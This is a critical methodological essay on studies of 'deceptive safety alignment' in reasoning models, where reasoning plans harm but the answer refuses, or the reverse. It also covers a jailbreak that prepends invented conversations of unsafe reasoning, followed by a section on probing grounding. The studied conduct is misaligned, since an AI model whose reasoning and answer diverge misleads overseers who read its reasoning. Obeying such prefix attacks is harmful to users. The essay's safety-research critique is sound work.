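Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) study cases where only the reasoning or only the answer is safe, such as when a model plans a harmful reply in its reasoning and then refuses. They call this deceptive safety alignment, although their measure detects inconsistency, not intent to deceive.

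To explain it, they made PCA plots of 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts in three models. They recorded the last token's state at the final layer, once where the reasoning begins and once where the answer begins. For each model, they standardised all 1,200 states and fitted a single PCA to them. In every model, the centres of the benign and harmful groups were much further apart at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning. The last column of the table shows how often the reasoning and the answer disagreed about safety on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests.

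| Model | Distance at start of reasoning | Distance at start of answer | Inconsistent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 18.6 | 49.6 | 23.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 8.5 | 59.1 | 26.2% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 15.2 | 64.1 | 0.0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models distinguish harmful from benign prompts more strongly when they answer than when they reason, and that this gap underlies the inconsistent replies. In the table, however, GPT-oss-20B has a large gap and no inconsistent replies, so the gap is evidently not sufficient to cause them. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation between the two.

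The term "answer stage" is also misleading. The team placed the marker that opens the answer directly after the one that opens the reasoning, which forced the models to skip reasoning. The plots therefore compare hidden states at two markers after the same prompt, and they don't show how a model's representation of a request changes as it reasons.

The larger distance may simply reflect how the reasoning and the answer begin. At the final layer, the last token's state mostly serves to predict the next word. Reasoning often opens with a stock phrase such as "Okay, so", whatever the request. An answer to a harmful request may begin with an apology, while answers to benign requests begin in many different ways. The states for harmful and benign requests would then lie further apart at the start of the answer than at the start of the reasoning, even if the model had detected the harm equally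 well at both points.

Zhou and colleagues also compared pairs of prompts by cosine similarity across all layers. Benign and harmful prompts were less similar to each other at the answer stage than at the reasoning stage, especially in the deeper layers, where the next word matters most. They measured pairs of harmful prompts at both stages but pairs of benign prompts only at the reasoning stage. The missing measurement matters because if benign prompts also become less similar to one another at the answer stage, the drop isn't specific to harm.

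The distances are hard to interpret without knowing the spread within each group. A gap of 18.6 between groups with a standard deviation of 5 separates them about as well as a gap of 49.6 between groups with a standard deviation of 13.3. Dividing each distance by the spread within the groups would take one extra line of code, and an AUC on the full hidden states would be even better.

The team's explanation for the gap is a change claim. They think reinforcement learning that rewards only safe answers concentrates the recognition of harm at the answer stage. The plots show only the original models, so they offer no comparison. Also, DeepSeek made the two R1 models in the table by training them to imitate a larger model's output, without reinforcement learning of their own.

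The training experiments in the same paper are a better test, and their results are mixed. One method rewarded only safe answers, while the paper's own method also rewarded reasoning that identifies harm. The next table shows how often the reasoning included a sentence identifying the harm and changing course after the researchers forced the model to start with an unsafe opening.

| Model | Original | Reward for safe answers only | Reward for reasoning and answers |
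|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 53.4% | 57.8% | 75.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 32.9% | 70.9% | 77.0% |

In the smaller model, rewarding only the answers left the reasoning almost unchanged, as Zhou and colleagues would expect. In the larger model, it more than doubled the share of safety-aware reasoning. Part of the increase came from practice with unsafe openings during training, but the share rose to 53.7% even without it. Measuring the distance between the groups in each trained model would have connected the plots to the explanation.

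### Arrows drawn by hand

Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026), in *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, compare plots from before and after training. They study an attack that places invented conversations before a request. In these conversations, the model appears to have reasoned its way to unsafe answers. To counter the attack, they include such conversations in training and reward safe and helpful replies.

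Their PCA plots again show 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts at the last token of the final layer, with and without the attack. Arrows mark how each group moves when the attack is added. In the original models, the arrows for both groups point towards the same region. The team reports that after training, the arrows are more nearly parallel and the groups stay apart. According to the captions, the team added the arrows by hand as a qualitative illustration.

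Without the attack, the benign and harmful prompts in these plots form well-separated clusters. Yet *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment* describes the groups as only weakly separated at the start of reasoning, in some of the same models and at the same layer. The prompts may differ, but the plots also include different other points, and the points included in a PCA affect how separate two groups look. That paper also fitted its axes to answer-stage states, whose large differences probably dominated the axes and made the reasoning-stage groups appear closer together.

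Zhou and colleagues rightly chose PCA over t-SNE because they wanted to compare directions of movement, but arrows that match in a 2D plot can still point in different directions in the full space. Suppose the attack moves the benign group by (1, 0, 3) and the harmful group by (1, 0, −3), and the plot shows only the first two coordinates. The arrows look identical, even though the groups move in almost opposite directions in three dimensions, with a cosine of −0.8. The team could have reported the cosine between the movements of the two group means in the full space. The axes also differ between the "before" and "after" plots, because each model has its own PCA.

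To check the plots, the team fitted probes at every layer of R1-Qwen-14B, using 500 benign and 500 harmful prompts without the attack. They then tested the frozen probes on 100 new prompts of each kind. Without the attack, the probes were nearly perfect at almost every layer. With it, they still classified nearly all benign prompts correctly, but at most layers they also classified nearly all harmful prompts as benign.

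Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attack selectively moves the harmful prompts and destroys their separation from the benign ones. The accuracies don't show this, because they would be the same if the attack shifted all scores equally towards the benign side, which would leave the gap between the groups unchanged.

The frozen probe's AUC and a refit probe would help settle the matter. A control with harmless conversations of the same length in front of the prompts would also help, since any long prefix might move the scores.

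After training, the same procedure gave better results for harmful prompts under attack. The probes did better than chance at many middle and later layers, though they still did poorly in early layers and were unstable with 16 invented conversations. The paper calls this a partial restoration, which fairly describes accuracy at the old cutoff.

The behavioural results are much clearer. Under attack with 16 conversations, 6.5% of the original model's answers to harmful requests were safe. Reinforcement learning raised this to 19.5% without the invented conversations and to 99.75% with them. The run without them is a good control because it separates the effect of the new training data from that of extra training. This is strong evidence that the training changed the model's behaviour.

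The probes separated harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly in the original model without any attack, but 50% of that model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. This is a reason to doubt that the model relies on the difference the probes detect. To support the claim that it does, Zhou and colleagues would need to push the hidden states of attacked prompts back across the cutoff and see whether the model starts to refuse.

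### Grounding: a relation that two texts can hide

Grounding is a relation between an answer and its evidence, so plots of it can mislead in an extra way. If the grounded answers come from one set of manual pages and the invented ones from another, the colours may only separate the pages. If the model wrote the answers, the invented ones may be longer or vaguer, and the colours may separate writing styles. Matching the answers for length won't fix this when each group has its own vocabulary.

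Probes have the same weakness. For example, a probe might identify Shi and colleagues' unanswerable questions by their wording. A better design makes it impossible to predict the label from either text alone.

The washing machine engineers could take a page that says to clean the filter every two months and make a copy that says six. They then pair both pages with both answers:

| | Answer: two months | Answer: six months |
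|---|---|---|
| Page: two months | Grounded | Not grounded |
| Page: six months | Not grounded | Grounded |

Each page and each answer appears equally often in both groups. Now suppose the model merely registers which page and which answer it has seen, so that its hidden state is a sum $u+v$ of a part for the page and a part for the answer. The mean of the grounded group is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(u_2+v_2)+(u_6+v_6)\right]$$

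and that of the other group is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(u_2+v_6)+(u_6+v_2)\right]$$

The two groups have equal means, so their average projections are the same along every direction. If a linear probe still tells the groups apart on new pages, the model must have somehow combined the page with the answer.

Repetition is still a possible shortcut, because a grounded answer repeats a number from the page. The engineers can block it by adding pages that mention both numbers, with two months for the filter and six for the hose, or by replacing some answers with paraphrases, such as "every eight weeks or so". The same design works for models that read images. Photographs of a red and a blue kettle, each paired with the answers "red" and "blue", give two grounded and two ungrounded pairs, and neither the picture nor the word alone predicts the label.

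The four-way design also separates grounding from truth. Suppose the filter needs cleaning every two months, but the page gives six months. The answer "six months" is then grounded but false, while "two months" is true but ungrounded. If a plot contains only true grounded answers and false invented ones, even a clean separation between them could reflect either truth or grounding.

Researchers who study a model's free-form answers usually need a judge to label them, and the judge's mistakes limit what any plot or probe can show. Suppose a plot shows 100 grounded and 100 ungrounded replies, and the judge wrongly labels 40 of the ungrounded ones as grounded, an error rate within the range that Jacovi and colleagues measured. Even if the hidden states separated the two kinds perfectly, 40 dots in the ungrounded cloud would have the wrong colour. A probe whose output depended only on whether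 a reply was truly grounded would have an AUC of about 0.86 against the judge's labels.

These labelling errors matter even more when comparing a model before and after training. If fine-tuning makes invented answers more obvious, the judge will catch more of them, and the colours will match the clouds of points better even if the hidden states separate the answers no better than before. Running the same four-way pairs through both models avoids this, because the texts and labels don't change.
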